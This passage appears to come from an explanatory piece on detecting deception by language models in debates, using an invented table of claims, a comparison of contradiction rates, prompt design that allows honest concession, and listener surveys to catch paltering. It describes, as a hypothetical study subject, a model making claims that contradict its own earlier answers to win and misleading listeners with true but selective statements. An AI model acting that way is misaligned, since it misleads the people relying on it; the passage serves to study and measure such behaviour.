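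In this invented example, a model makes 20 claims about those facts during a debate:

| | Model had earlier said it was true | Model had earlier said it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 12 | 1 |
| Claim is false | 4 | 3 |

A fact-checker would count seven of the 20 claims as false. Four of those were errors, because the model had given the same wrong answers earlier, when it had nothing to gain. The other three contradict its earlier answers, and so does one claim that happened to be true. These last four claims look like attempts to deceive.

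Some contradictions would come from inconsistency, since models can answer the same question differently at different times. Researchers could estimate how many by comparing how often a model contradicts its earlier answers in claims that help its side and in claims that don't. If the rate were 20% for claims that help and 5% for the rest, inconsistency alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

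The model would also need the option to be honest. If the prompt forbids debaters to concede, a false claim may show only that the model followed its instructions. A better test would let it concede a point, or admit that it has no example, without automatically losing the debate. The instructions should neither ask for invented evidence nor permit it. Honesty should still put the model at some disadvantage, because a test in which it loses nothing by telling the truth shows little about whether it would deceive.

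Checking claims one by one would miss paltering, but researchers could detect it by asking listeners afterwards in how many of the six cities traffic fell. If the model had earlier correctly answered one, but its listeners now thought four or five, it would have misled them even if every sentence was true. Running the test with and without an opponent would show how much of this false impression survives a rebuttal.
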